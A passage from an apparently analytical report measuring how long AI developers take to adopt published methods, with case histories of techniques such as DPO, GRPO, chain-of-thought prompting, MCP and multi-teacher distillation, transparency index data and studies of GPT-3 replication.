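| Transformer | June 2017 | Llama 3 | 85 | GPT-1 (12) |
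| Rotary position embedding | February 2021 | Llama 3 | 42 | PaLM (14) |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Llama 3 | 26 | – |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 3 | 14 | Llama 2 (2) |
| FP8 training | October 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | – |
| DeepSeekMoE* | January 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | DeepSeek-V2 (4) |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | – |
| Multi-head latent attention* | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | DeepSeek-V2 (0) |
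| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing* | August 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | – |
| Muon | December 2024 | DeepSeek-V4 | 16 | Kimi K2 (7) |

An asterisk marks self-adoption. A dash means the table lists no earlier model, though there may have been one. Rotary position embedding represents word order, and FlashAttention computes attention faster without changing the result. DeepSeekMoE is a mixture-of-experts design, and the load-balancing method spreads work evenly among the experts. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the stored keys and values.

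The fourth column gives the age of each method when a particular model came out, which can be much longer than the adoption lag. OpenAI's GPT-1 used the transformer within 12 months of its publication, so AI companies did not wait seven years to adopt it. Later models kept it, including DeepSeek-V4, for which the same subtraction would give almost nine years. The age in any one model is therefore only an upper limit on the adoption lag, and a researcher has to search earlier models for the first use.

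Measuring to Llama 2, an earlier model, reduces the lag for grouped-query attention from 14 months to two. Even two months may be too long, because Google researchers posted the method in May 2023 and Meta had been training the Llama 2 models since January. Meta's engineers may have adopted the method very quickly after reading the preprint, or they may have chosen a similar design before it appeared, which would make the lag zero or negative.

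Grouped-query attention generalises multi-query attention, a 2019 method in which all the heads share a single set of keys and values. Counting from 2019 instead would give a lag of more than three years. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that multi-query attention took time to become important because its inventors tested it mostly on small models, for which memory was not a major concern. Its value became clear only as models grew. By contrast, layer normalisation, which makes training more stable, already helped the much smaller networks of 2016. Some long lags may therefore have little to do with how fast information spreads, since developers may know about a method for years before they have a model large enough to need it.

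Multi-token prediction is the clearest case in the table of one company adopting another's method. It trains a language model to predict several tokens at a time instead of the usual one. Researchers at Meta published the method in April 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used it, eight months later. DeepSeek reported that pretraining took less than two months, so the lag to first use in training was probably about six months. Barnett does not list the method for Meta's Llama 3, which came out three months after the paper.

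Even this lag depends on what counts as the same method. DeepSeek designed its own version of multi-token prediction, which Barnett lists separately and dates to the DeepSeek-V3 report. The lag is eight months for the general idea and zero for DeepSeek's version. FP8 training has a similar problem, because the catalogue links it to three papers, which give lags of 31, 28 and 14 months. The table uses the most recent paper because it was about training large language models in FP8. The oldest studied 8-bit formats for neural networks in general, and the other was about running trained models with 8-bit numbers.

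Across the whole catalogue, the median method was 41 months old when Llama 3 came out and 28 months old when DeepSeek-V3 did. Much of that difference comes from self-adoption. Barnett notes that DeepSeek developed five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 methods itself. Those five had a median age of six months, compared with 39 months for the other 12. These are ages, not adoption lags, and the 12 include the transformer and a programming technique from 2014.

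The newer methods in the table have shorter lags, but this doesn't show that adoption is getting faster, because a method published in October 2023 could have been at most 14 months old in a model released in December 2024.

Barnett also relied on the developers' citations, and warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. A developer may also cite a paper that it did not learn the method from. For example, the catalogue links Llama 3 to a May 2024 paper on annealing, which here means training on especially good data near the end of pretraining. Meta published its Llama 3 report only two months later, so its engineers may already have been using annealing and cited the paper because it described a similar practice.

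### Muon and other recent adoptions

Muon has a better-documented history than most pretraining methods. Jordan and colleagues published their blog post in December 2024. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, published its larger test in February 2025 and released Kimi K2, which it had trained with Muon, that July. The release came seven months after the blog post and about five months after the larger test. The five-month lag is weak evidence of how quickly companies pick up outside research, because Moonshot had run the test itself.

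DeepSeek released V3, trained with AdamW, weeks after the Muon blog post. It released V4, trained with Muon, in April 2026. DeepSeek therefore took at most 16 months to adopt Muon, and probably much less, because it had to pretrain V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens before releasing it.

Using Muon at this scale took substantial engineering work. The optimizer adjusts the proposed change to a whole grid of weights so that the change is about equally strong in every direction. This is simple on one chip, but large training runs split each grid across many chips. In an earlier approach, every chip reassembled the full grid and repeated the same calculation. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, describes a version that assigns each grid to a single chip. The developers also had to fit the optimizer's data into memory and find an efficient way to keep values in the attention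 calculation from growing too large.

DeepSeek changed Muon differently, performing its central calculation in ten steps, eight to get close to the target quickly and two to settle on it. It didn't need Moonshot's safeguard against very large attention values because its architecture already limited them. All three companies count as adopters of Muon, but each had to adapt it, and that work accounts for some of the lag.

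Other methods in DeepSeek-V4 varied widely in age when the model was released. Its first few layers use hash routing, a fixed rule that assigns each token to experts according to which token it is. Hash routing dates from 2021, about five years before V4. DeepSeek also considered hyper-connections, a published way to widen the path that carries information between layers, but found that training often became unstable when many layers used them. It adopted a constrained version from a 2026 paper, published only months before V4's release. For attention sinks, which let an attention head give little weight to any of the earlier tokens, DeepSeek cites both a 2024 academic paper and a 2025 OpenAI publication. A developer can learn of a method through another developer's work, so the date of the original paper may not be when the later adopter first noticed the method.

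By August 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and the developers of Motif 3 had all reported using Muon. A researcher still could not calculate Muon's majority lag for frontier systems, because too many other developers did not publish which optimizer they used.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. *Frontier Lag* cites the drop from 2024 to 2025 as evidence of growing secrecy.

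The drop between 2024 and 2025 exaggerates the change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made some of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, with four scored for the first time. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, and many reports contained previously unpublished information. In 2025 only seven of the 13 companies submitted one, and the team had to search public documents for the other six.

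There are still signs of a real decline. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, with falls of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Changes in the indicators could explain some of this, but not why AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation in 2024 and not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies described their stages of training and what the model learned to do in each, with only about half doing so in 2025.

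For measuring lags, the current level of disclosure matters more than the trend. Five of the 13 companies described their model's architecture in detail, and only IBM released code that would let others train the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the four indicators for basic model information, such as size and components. Anthropic met one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their weights, each met three.

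These scores cover models from the first half of 2025, but developers still differed in how much they disclosed in 2026. DeepSeek named its optimizer in a short model card, while Anthropic described the training data for Claude Fable 5 only as a "proprietary mix". Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Most of what outsiders can learn about the adoption of pretraining methods therefore comes from models ranked just below the leaders.

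For any single method, this secrecy can only make the lag to first use look longer. The eight months for multi-token prediction and the seven for Muon are therefore upper limits, because a closed developer could have used either method earlier without disclosing it. If disclosure keeps falling, measured lags could get longer even if the real lags stay the same or shrink.

An average across many methods is harder to correct. Secrecy makes individual lags too long, but a list like Barnett's leaves out methods that developers adopted later or not at all, which makes the average too short. Secrecy could also make majority lags either too long or too short, depending on whether closed companies tend to adopt methods before or after open ones.

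## Case histories of post-training, prompting and agent techniques

An outsider can read some design choices from a released model's configuration file, but post-training recipes, prompts and agent software leave fewer traces there. A researcher therefore has to date the adoption of these techniques one at a time, by finding the first paper on each and the first document that shows a frontier system using it.

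These documents differ in how firmly they tie the system to the paper, so each case below has a grade. A link is "stated" if the developer names the technique, or cites the paper, as something it used. It is "inferred from behaviour" if the developer doesn't mention the technique but the technique would explain how the system acts. It is "similar in form" if the product does the same kind of thing as the paper describes and no stronger evidence connects them. Even a stated link shows only that the developer used the technique, not that it would have lacked the technique without the paper.

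All the lags are differences between calendar months, so any of them could be off by a few weeks.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then trains to score well with that second model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by researchers at Stanford University, does away with both the second model and the reinforcement learning. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the chatbot trains on the pairs themselves, by minimising

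loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here p(w) and p(l) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and p₀ marks the same probabilities before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was, or the rejected one less likely.

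The preprint on direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared in May 2023. Meta stated that it used DPO in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which came out with its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, a lag of 14 months. Meta had also tried PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

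Meta modified the published recipe. Both answers in a pair contain the same formatting tokens, so the loss pushes the probability of those tokens up and down at once. Meta suspected that this made some models repeat themselves or stop abruptly, so it excluded these tokens from the loss. It also added a term that keeps the absolute probability of the preferred answers high. Meta ran the whole procedure six times, with new human comparisons each time.

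The lag was at most 14 months. Meta's announcement of smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024, 11 months after the preprint, had already listed both PPO and DPO. The French company Mistral had reported using DPO for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in December 2023, after seven months, but it compared that model with GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4, so the model was some way behind the frontier. The lag is therefore 7, 11 or 14 months, depending on how capable a model has to be to count as frontier.

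In December 2024, OpenAI began offering DPO to customers as a way to customise its models. This proves that OpenAI had working code by then, but not that it had used DPO to train its own products.

### Group relative policy optimization

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs to know whether an answer scored better or worse than expected. PPO trains an extra model, called a critic, to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the average of the group:

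advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Without a critic, a developer has to hold two copies of the model's weights in memory instead of three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

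DeepSeek named GRPO in its report on DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, three months after the DeepSeekMath paper. The best-known use of GRPO is DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, 11 months after the DeepSeekMath paper. Both are cases of self-adoption, and R1 mainly shows that a company can have a method for almost a year before putting it to its best-known use.

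Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, and its technical report that December listed DPO and GRPO as successive steps in their post-training. The first documented outside adoption of GRPO therefore took at most seven months and came four months before R1.

*The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) describes GRPO as the research highlight of the year and notes that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after R1. Other reinforcement learning algorithms can also train a reasoning model, so a closed developer's release of one is not evidence that it used GRPO. Raschka also credits the R1 paper with introducing GRPO. Measuring from that paper's date would give a lag of zero for R1 and minus four months for Qwen2.5.

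Raschka lists about a dozen changes to GRPO, from companies and universities, that developers of leading models later adopted. IcePop is a small fix of this kind. Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the weights with another, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. IcePop leaves out any token whose two probabilities differ too much. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group described it in a blog post in September 2025. Four months later, Xiaomi cited the post and applied the filter in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA used IcePop by name in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published in June.

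Trying out such methods can be cheap. Raschka cites DeepSeek's estimate that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 cost $294,000, against a widely quoted figure of around $5 million for V3 itself. (Both figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments.)

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, but did not keep them. Researchers had promoted these models for years. In a passage that Raschka quotes, DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts because the benefit did not justify the extra computation. Building a survival curve requires this kind of result, but developers seldom publish it.

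### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The technique is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the intermediate steps written out. The model then writes its own steps before answering. This makes large models much better at problems such as multi-step arithmetic, without any change to their weights.

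For users, the lag was close to zero. OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 two months earlier, and the paper included GPT-3 results, so readers could copy the examples from the preprint and try them the same day. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues made the method even easier to use by showing that the sentence "Let's think step by step" often worked without any examples. Nobody recorded when most users began prompting this way.

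Developers soon began to report test results with chain-of-thought prompts. Google did so for its PaLM model in April 2022, a lag of three months, though this was self-adoption and the two papers shared authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, gave the model's score on a set of school maths problems with five chain-of-thought examples in the prompt. This is a stated link with a lag of 14 months. Reporting such results is a weak form of adoption, because a developer can use a prompt for a test without using it in the product.

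The third lag runs until developers trained models to reason in this way without a special prompt. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, 32 months after the paper, and said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively before answering. The link to the practice is stated, since OpenAI used the same term, but the 2022 paper contains no reinforcement learning, and Google had not described the training method that o1 needed.

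There is also evidence of earlier training. Google fine-tuned Flan-PaLM partly on chain-of-thought examples in October 2022, nine months after the paper. In April 2023 Chen and colleagues, in *When Do You Need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that ChatGPT often wrote out the steps of arithmetic problems unasked, and that asking for the steps no longer helped. They considered it plausible that OpenAI had trained the model on such problems with the steps included. If so, the lag was at most 15 months, but this is inferred from the model's behaviour. ChatGPT might instead have learned to write out steps from ordinary worked solutions in its training data, independently of the paper.

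The same paper therefore has a lag of zero months if the end point is use by the public, 14 months if it is use in a rival's reported results, and 32 months if it is a model whose main selling point was trained reasoning. All three are valid. A forecaster who wants to know what people can do with current models should use the zero-month lag. Someone who wants to know when the idea changed how companies build models should use the 32-month lag, or the 15-month lag if the inference about ChatGPT is sound.

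OpenAI clearly knew about chain-of-thought prompting by March 2023, so the 18 months between GPT-4 and o1 had little to do with how quickly the idea spread. OpenAI still had to find a way of training models that made long reasoning useful, and that research took time. The start date is also open to dispute, because another Google team had published scratchpads, a method for training models to write out intermediate steps, in November 2021, before chain-of-thought prompting was published.

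### ReAct, Toolformer and commercial tool use

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added actions to written reasoning. Its prompts show a model writing a thought, issuing a command such as a Wikipedia search, and reading the result before writing its next thought. Researchers from Princeton University and Google posted the paper in October 2022.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023), mostly by researchers at Meta, trains a language model to call tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The model first inserts possible calls into ordinary text. A filter keeps only the calls whose results make the following words easier to predict, and the model then trains on the text with those calls included.

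OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, which let the chatbot browse the web, run code and call other companies' services. In June it released models fine-tuned to recognise when to call an outside function and to write the call in the right format. The lag was five months from ReAct to the plugins and four months from Toolformer to the June models.

Both links show at most a similarity in form. For the browsing plugin, OpenAI credited WebGPT, its own 2021 system, and similar work elsewhere. Microsoft announced a Bing chatbot that searched the web two days before the Toolformer preprint, so if the technique is "tool use", its lag from Toolformer is slightly negative. If the technique is Toolformer's particular filter, nothing in OpenAI's description of its function-calling models suggests that OpenAI used it.

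A firmer link to ReAct appeared in July 2024, 21 months after the paper. To teach Llama 3 to use several tools in a row, Meta generated examples that mixed reasoning steps with tool calls, a format that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes as similar to ReAct. A study would record a lag of five months for ReAct if it accepted resemblance as evidence, but 21 if it accepted only the developer's word. The true lag could easily be close to the shorter figure, since commercial tools that alternated between writing and searching were widespread long before Meta cited the paper. But counting every resemblance will also credit papers for things that companies were already doing.

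### Academic coding agents and developers' own

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, makes changes and runs tests in a software project by itself. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), from Princeton, gave an existing model a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and showed it the result of each command before it chose the next. The team argued that this "agent-computer interface" deserved as much care as the screens and menus that people use. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports and requests on GitHub. The code came out in April 2024 and the paper in May.

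In October 2024, six months after SWE-agent's release, Anthropic reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on a cleaned-up subset of the same test. Its agent had two tools, one to run terminal commands and one to view and edit files. Anthropic released its product Claude Code in February 2025, ten months after SWE-agent's release.

The resemblance is clear, and an Anthropic guide from December 2024 also urged developers to invest in good "agent-computer interfaces". The shared term is some evidence that people at Anthropic had read the paper or heard its ideas second-hand. But any programmer would think first of a terminal and a file editor, so the grade is still "similar in form".

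Since then, developers have moved some of the design into training. Xiaomi's coding agent for MiMo-V2-Flash has three tools, which run commands, replace text in a file, and end the task. Its very short prompt prescribes no workflow, because Xiaomi wanted the model to discover good practices during reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 coding tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting changed similarly when o1 made the worked examples unnecessary. An analyst looking for SWE-agent's original commands in a 2026 system could miss an influence that remains, or credit the paper with habits the model learned by trial and error.

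Developers openly use outside coding agents to test their models. For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai ran SWE-bench inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using its own version of the instructions. It ran some other tests inside Claude Code, a competitor's product. Links like these are easy to document, but they concern only testing, and a company may sell a different agent from the one it uses for benchmarks.

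### The Model Context Protocol

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The owner of a calendar or a database writes one connector, and every application that follows the protocol can use it. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could need 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but needs only 110 implementations of a shared protocol, one for each application and tool.

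Anthropic's desktop application supported MCP from the start. OpenAI added support to its software kit for building agents four months later, in March 2025, and promised it for ChatGPT. In April, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced that Google's Gemini models would support it too. These links are stated, and they are unusually secure because an application cannot be compatible with MCP by coincidence.

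By February 2026, MCP support was common enough to appear in benchmarks. Z.ai tested GLM-5 on MCP-Atlas, which measures how well models carry out multi-step tasks with MCP tools. Z.ai also used another company's agent, equipped with an MCP tool that controls a web browser, to grade the websites GLM-5 built.

MCP's adoption is a poor guide to how fast research methods spread. Anthropic wanted competitors to adopt it because a connector is more useful when more applications support it, and competitors that did so gained access to every existing connector. Labs get no such compatibility benefit from adopting a new training method that others use. OpenAI's models could also call tools more than a year before MCP existed. Without Anthropic's publication, its rivals would still have had tool use and would probably have agreed on a different shared format.

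### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

A more recent post-training technique spread quickly when many developers had the same problem. They can use reinforcement learning to make one version of a model very good at maths and another very good at coding, but customers want a single model that is good at both. Training a model on everything at once often improves one skill at the expense of another.

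The MiMo-V2-Flash report from January 2026 introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) as a solution. Xiaomi first trains a set of specialists. A student model then writes its own answers, and the specialist for that subject grades every token:

reward = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the reward is 0.69. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the reward is −1.10. This feedback is far more detailed than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which may give one score for an answer of thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that every developer using this kind of training cites the more detailed feedback to justify it.

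In Xiaomi's tests, the student's score on a maths contest rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the best teacher's 93.9. On real coding problems it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just short of the teacher's 74.2. On a web-search test, the student closed only 2.9 points of the 9.2-point gap between it and its teacher.

The table lists the main uses stated by other developers. The lags are measured from the January report and may be about a month too short, because Xiaomi had released the model itself in December 2025.

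| Model | Date | Months | How the developer used the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 1 | To recover skills lost in later training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 3 | To merge specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 5 | To merge more than ten teachers, in two rounds |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 6 | To merge twelve specialists |
| Beam | November 2026 | 10 | To merge experts in agent tasks and alignment |

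The one-month lag for GLM-5 is an unreliable measure of how long adoption took. GLM-5's teachers were copies of the model from earlier stages of its own training, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) interprets this as a way to preserve old behaviour rather than combine specialists. Z.ai cited several earlier works as well as Xiaomi's report. Because the two reports came out so close together, Z.ai's engineers may well have had their own version running before Xiaomi published.

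DeepSeek-V4 is a closer match. DeepSeek trained its specialists with GRPO and then replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with distillation from many teachers. It credited two sources other than Xiaomi for this step. *MiniLLM*, a paper first posted in June 2023, describes training a small model on its own outputs with a larger model's guidance. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post from October 2025, repeated a recipe Alibaba had used for its Qwen3 models. The lag is therefore 34 months if counted from the underlying idea in *MiniLLM*, 6 months from the blog post, or 3 months from Xiaomi's publication of the particular version DeepSeek used, though DeepSeek may not have learned it from Xiaomi.

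Using the June 2026 preprint date of DeepSeek's report as the end date would add two months to the interval, because the model came out in April. A reference in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that outside researchers had opened the report by 14 May.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* cites Xiaomi's report, so five months is the best-supported lag for MOPD itself. NVIDIA had trained the teachers and the student in parallel on different data, and the teachers gave poor guidance on answers written in a style unlike their own. To fix this, NVIDIA briefly trained the student on the teachers' data, which brought it closer to them. *MOPD* (2026), a separate paper on the method, likewise found that training was stable only when the teachers shared an origin with the student. That paper appeared in June 2026, after at least three other developers had reported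 using some form of the method, so a database that used its publication as the start date would record several negative lags.

The Nemotron report also documents a way for abilities to spread between models without any transfer of methods. NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write solutions to about 95,000 maths problems, then used those solutions to train one of its teacher models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been available for about two months when NVIDIA published the report.

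*MOPD-Router* (2026), which by September 2026 could add Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the list, goes too far in calling the method "a consensus among leading LLM vendors". The vendors it cites all publish technical reports, and the closed companies with the strongest models do not reveal how they combine skills. Not all open developers use the method either. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, describes training separate experts and merging their weights directly, an approach MOPD was supposed to improve on. NVIDIA used MOPD for only one of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) come from smaller companies, Upstage and Reflection, whose models are not at the frontier. The method has a short adoption lag, but its majority lag cannot be measured yet.

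### Whether techniques that need no retraining spread faster

Prompts are easier to try than training methods, so they should have shorter lags. The table below lists the cases used to check this. An asterisk marks self-adoption.

| Technique | First described | Documented use | Months | Retraining | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3, July 2024 | 14 | Yes | Stated |
| GRPO* | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 | Yes | Stated |
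| GRPO* | February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11 | Yes | Stated |
| GRPO | February 2024 | Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 7 | Yes | Stated |
| IcePop | September 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | 4 | Yes | Stated |
| Chain of thought, by users | January 2022 | GPT-3, January 2022 | 0 | No | Stated by the paper |
| Chain of thought, in tests* | January 2022 | PaLM, April 2022 | 3 | No | Stated |
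| Chain of thought, in tests | January 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 | No | Stated |
| Chain of thought, in training | January 2022 | ChatGPT, by April 2023 | 15 | Yes | Inferred from behaviour |
| Chain of thought, in training | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 32 | Yes | Stated for the practice |
| ReAct | October 2022 | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | 5 | No | Similar in form |
| ReAct | October 2022 | Llama 3, July 2024 | 21 | Yes | Stated |
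| Toolformer | February 2023 | OpenAI function calling, June 2023 | 4 | Yes | Similar in form |
| SWE-agent | April 2024 | Anthropic's coding agent, October 2024 | 6 | No | Similar in form |
| MCP | November 2024 | OpenAI's agent kit, March 2025 | 4 | No | Stated |
| MOPD | January 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 3 | Yes | Stated, crediting others |
| MOPD | January 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 5 | Yes | Stated |

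A fair comparison leaves out self-adoption and use by the public, and takes the shortest remaining lag for each technique in each form. Without retraining, the lags are 4, 5, 6 and 14 months, with a median of 5.5. With retraining, they are 3, 4, 4, 7, 14, 15 and 21 months, with a median of 7. Pairing each lag in one group with each lag in the other gives 28 pairs. The lag without retraining was shorter in 15.5 of them, counting ties as half, compared with an expected 14 if retraining made no difference. Restricting the comparison to stated links leaves only two lags without retraining, 4 and 14 months, and the medians become 9 months without retraining and 10.5 with it.

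The difference is therefore small and could easily be due to chance. Comparing two forms of the same technique supports the idea more strongly. Chain of thought appeared in GPT-4's test results 18 months before o1, and a commercial product resembling ReAct appeared 16 months before Meta reported training on similar examples. But the first gap shrinks to a month if ChatGPT had already been trained on chain-of-thought examples, and the second relies on the product's resemblance to ReAct, which is weaker evidence of a link than Meta's report.

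The difference may be small partly because post-training is much quicker than pretraining, and a developer can apply a new method to a model it already has. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run for Beam, which it believes to be among the largest by any open developer, took four weeks. Techniques that need no retraining can also be slow to reach customers, because a company still has to build a product around them and decide that the product is safe to release. Ease of use may matter most for people outside the companies, who could use chain-of-thought prompts immediately but could not have trained o1.

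These cases show that outside developers sometimes adopt a published post-training method within three to seven months. They cannot show how often this happens, because the table includes only successes (process reward models have no row), and MOPD and IcePop are too new to have long lags.

Missing evidence probably also affects the two groups differently. A technical report is a natural place for a company to name its training algorithm, but the company may never describe the prompts and software around the finished model. Techniques that don't require retraining would then seem to reach frontier systems more slowly than they do.

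## Evidence from replications and from gaps between models

Companies that keep their methods secret still release models, and outsiders can test what those models do. Two kinds of study use such tests. A replication study starts from one well-known system and finds when the first successful copy appeared. A gap study scores many models on a common scale and calculates how many months one group trails another. Usually the trailing group is models with downloadable weights and the leading group is closed models.

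Both kinds of evidence measure how capabilities spread, not how methods are adopted. They are still useful because they cover closed developers, which citations and technical reports mostly miss, and one of them includes a rare estimate of how long rediscovery takes.

### How long developers took to match GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier did most of the research in mid-2022, so the results describe the field as it was then.

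Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer had trained it to predict text, using at least 10²³ calculations (about a third of the amount used for GPT-3). The model also had to be dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. The standard for a replication was stricter. The developer had to train a model from scratch with the same architecture as the original and match its benchmark scores to within 2%.

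OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months later. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It was also the first model of GPT-3's quality whose weights many outside researchers could get, although they had to apply.

The two figures have different endpoints. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish a paper on it for another year, so an outsider relying on publications would have measured more than 18 months instead of 7. The 23 months for OPT-175B run to publication, about four months after Meta finished training it.

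Cottier estimated that Meta's project to copy GPT-3 took 78 days up to a trained model, including 33 days of training. Most of the rest of the 23 months passed before a company with enough resources decided to make a copy and share it. Meanwhile, developers had built nine other GPT-3-like models by extending published work, but had not made the weights of any of them widely available.

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was access to computing power, followed by expertise in training large models. A shortage of ideas was not a significant obstacle, because developers had published most of the important ones. The computing for GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, and experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. Two years later, with better chips and software, Meta's replication cost an estimated $1.7 million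 for the final run and $6 million in total. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to copy GPT-3 but ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models would improve as they got larger. For these two companies, GPT-3's results were more valuable than the details of its training. However, a DeepMind researcher told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push inside the company. Seven months therefore underestimates how long DeepMind would have needed to build Gopher from scratch.

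Published details helped smaller teams more. Cottier estimated that reusing GPT-3's published training settings saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. Knowing all the settings would save any developer copying a model like GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%.

### Rediscovery time and delayed publication

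Cottier also directly estimated how long rediscovery would have taken if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier paper on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more computation and data. Cottier estimated that another developer would have discovered either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities within 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Most studies of adoption leave out rediscovery time.

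It is also largely a judgement. A separate calculation estimated that people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3 to arrive 11 months later than it did. That figure combined trends in training computation with a remark by one researcher, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other companies in this direction about a year early. Cottier could not tell whether rivals had reacted to the paper, to the publicity after it, or to inside knowledge before it. Rethink Priorities warns that many of the study's estimates span a factor of ten and that many conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

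GPT-3 was also an unusual case because it required an expensive bet on scale that other companies could have afforded but had not made. Most published methods are smaller changes that a developer can test cheaply, so their rediscovery times could be quite different.

OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publishing their results. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Both seem to have done this partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

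An adoption lag starts at publication, so it leaves out any delay before then. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. By that estimate, DeepMind produced a better model 14 months after GPT-3 was trained, but only 7 months after the GPT-3 paper was published.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI's o1 is a more recent case, in which the company revealed much less about its methods. An early public hint came in November 2023, when Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relayed the report and gave the project's name, Q*. Journalists later linked Q* to the research behind o1, but a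 rival could not have learned how to train such a model from the name alone.

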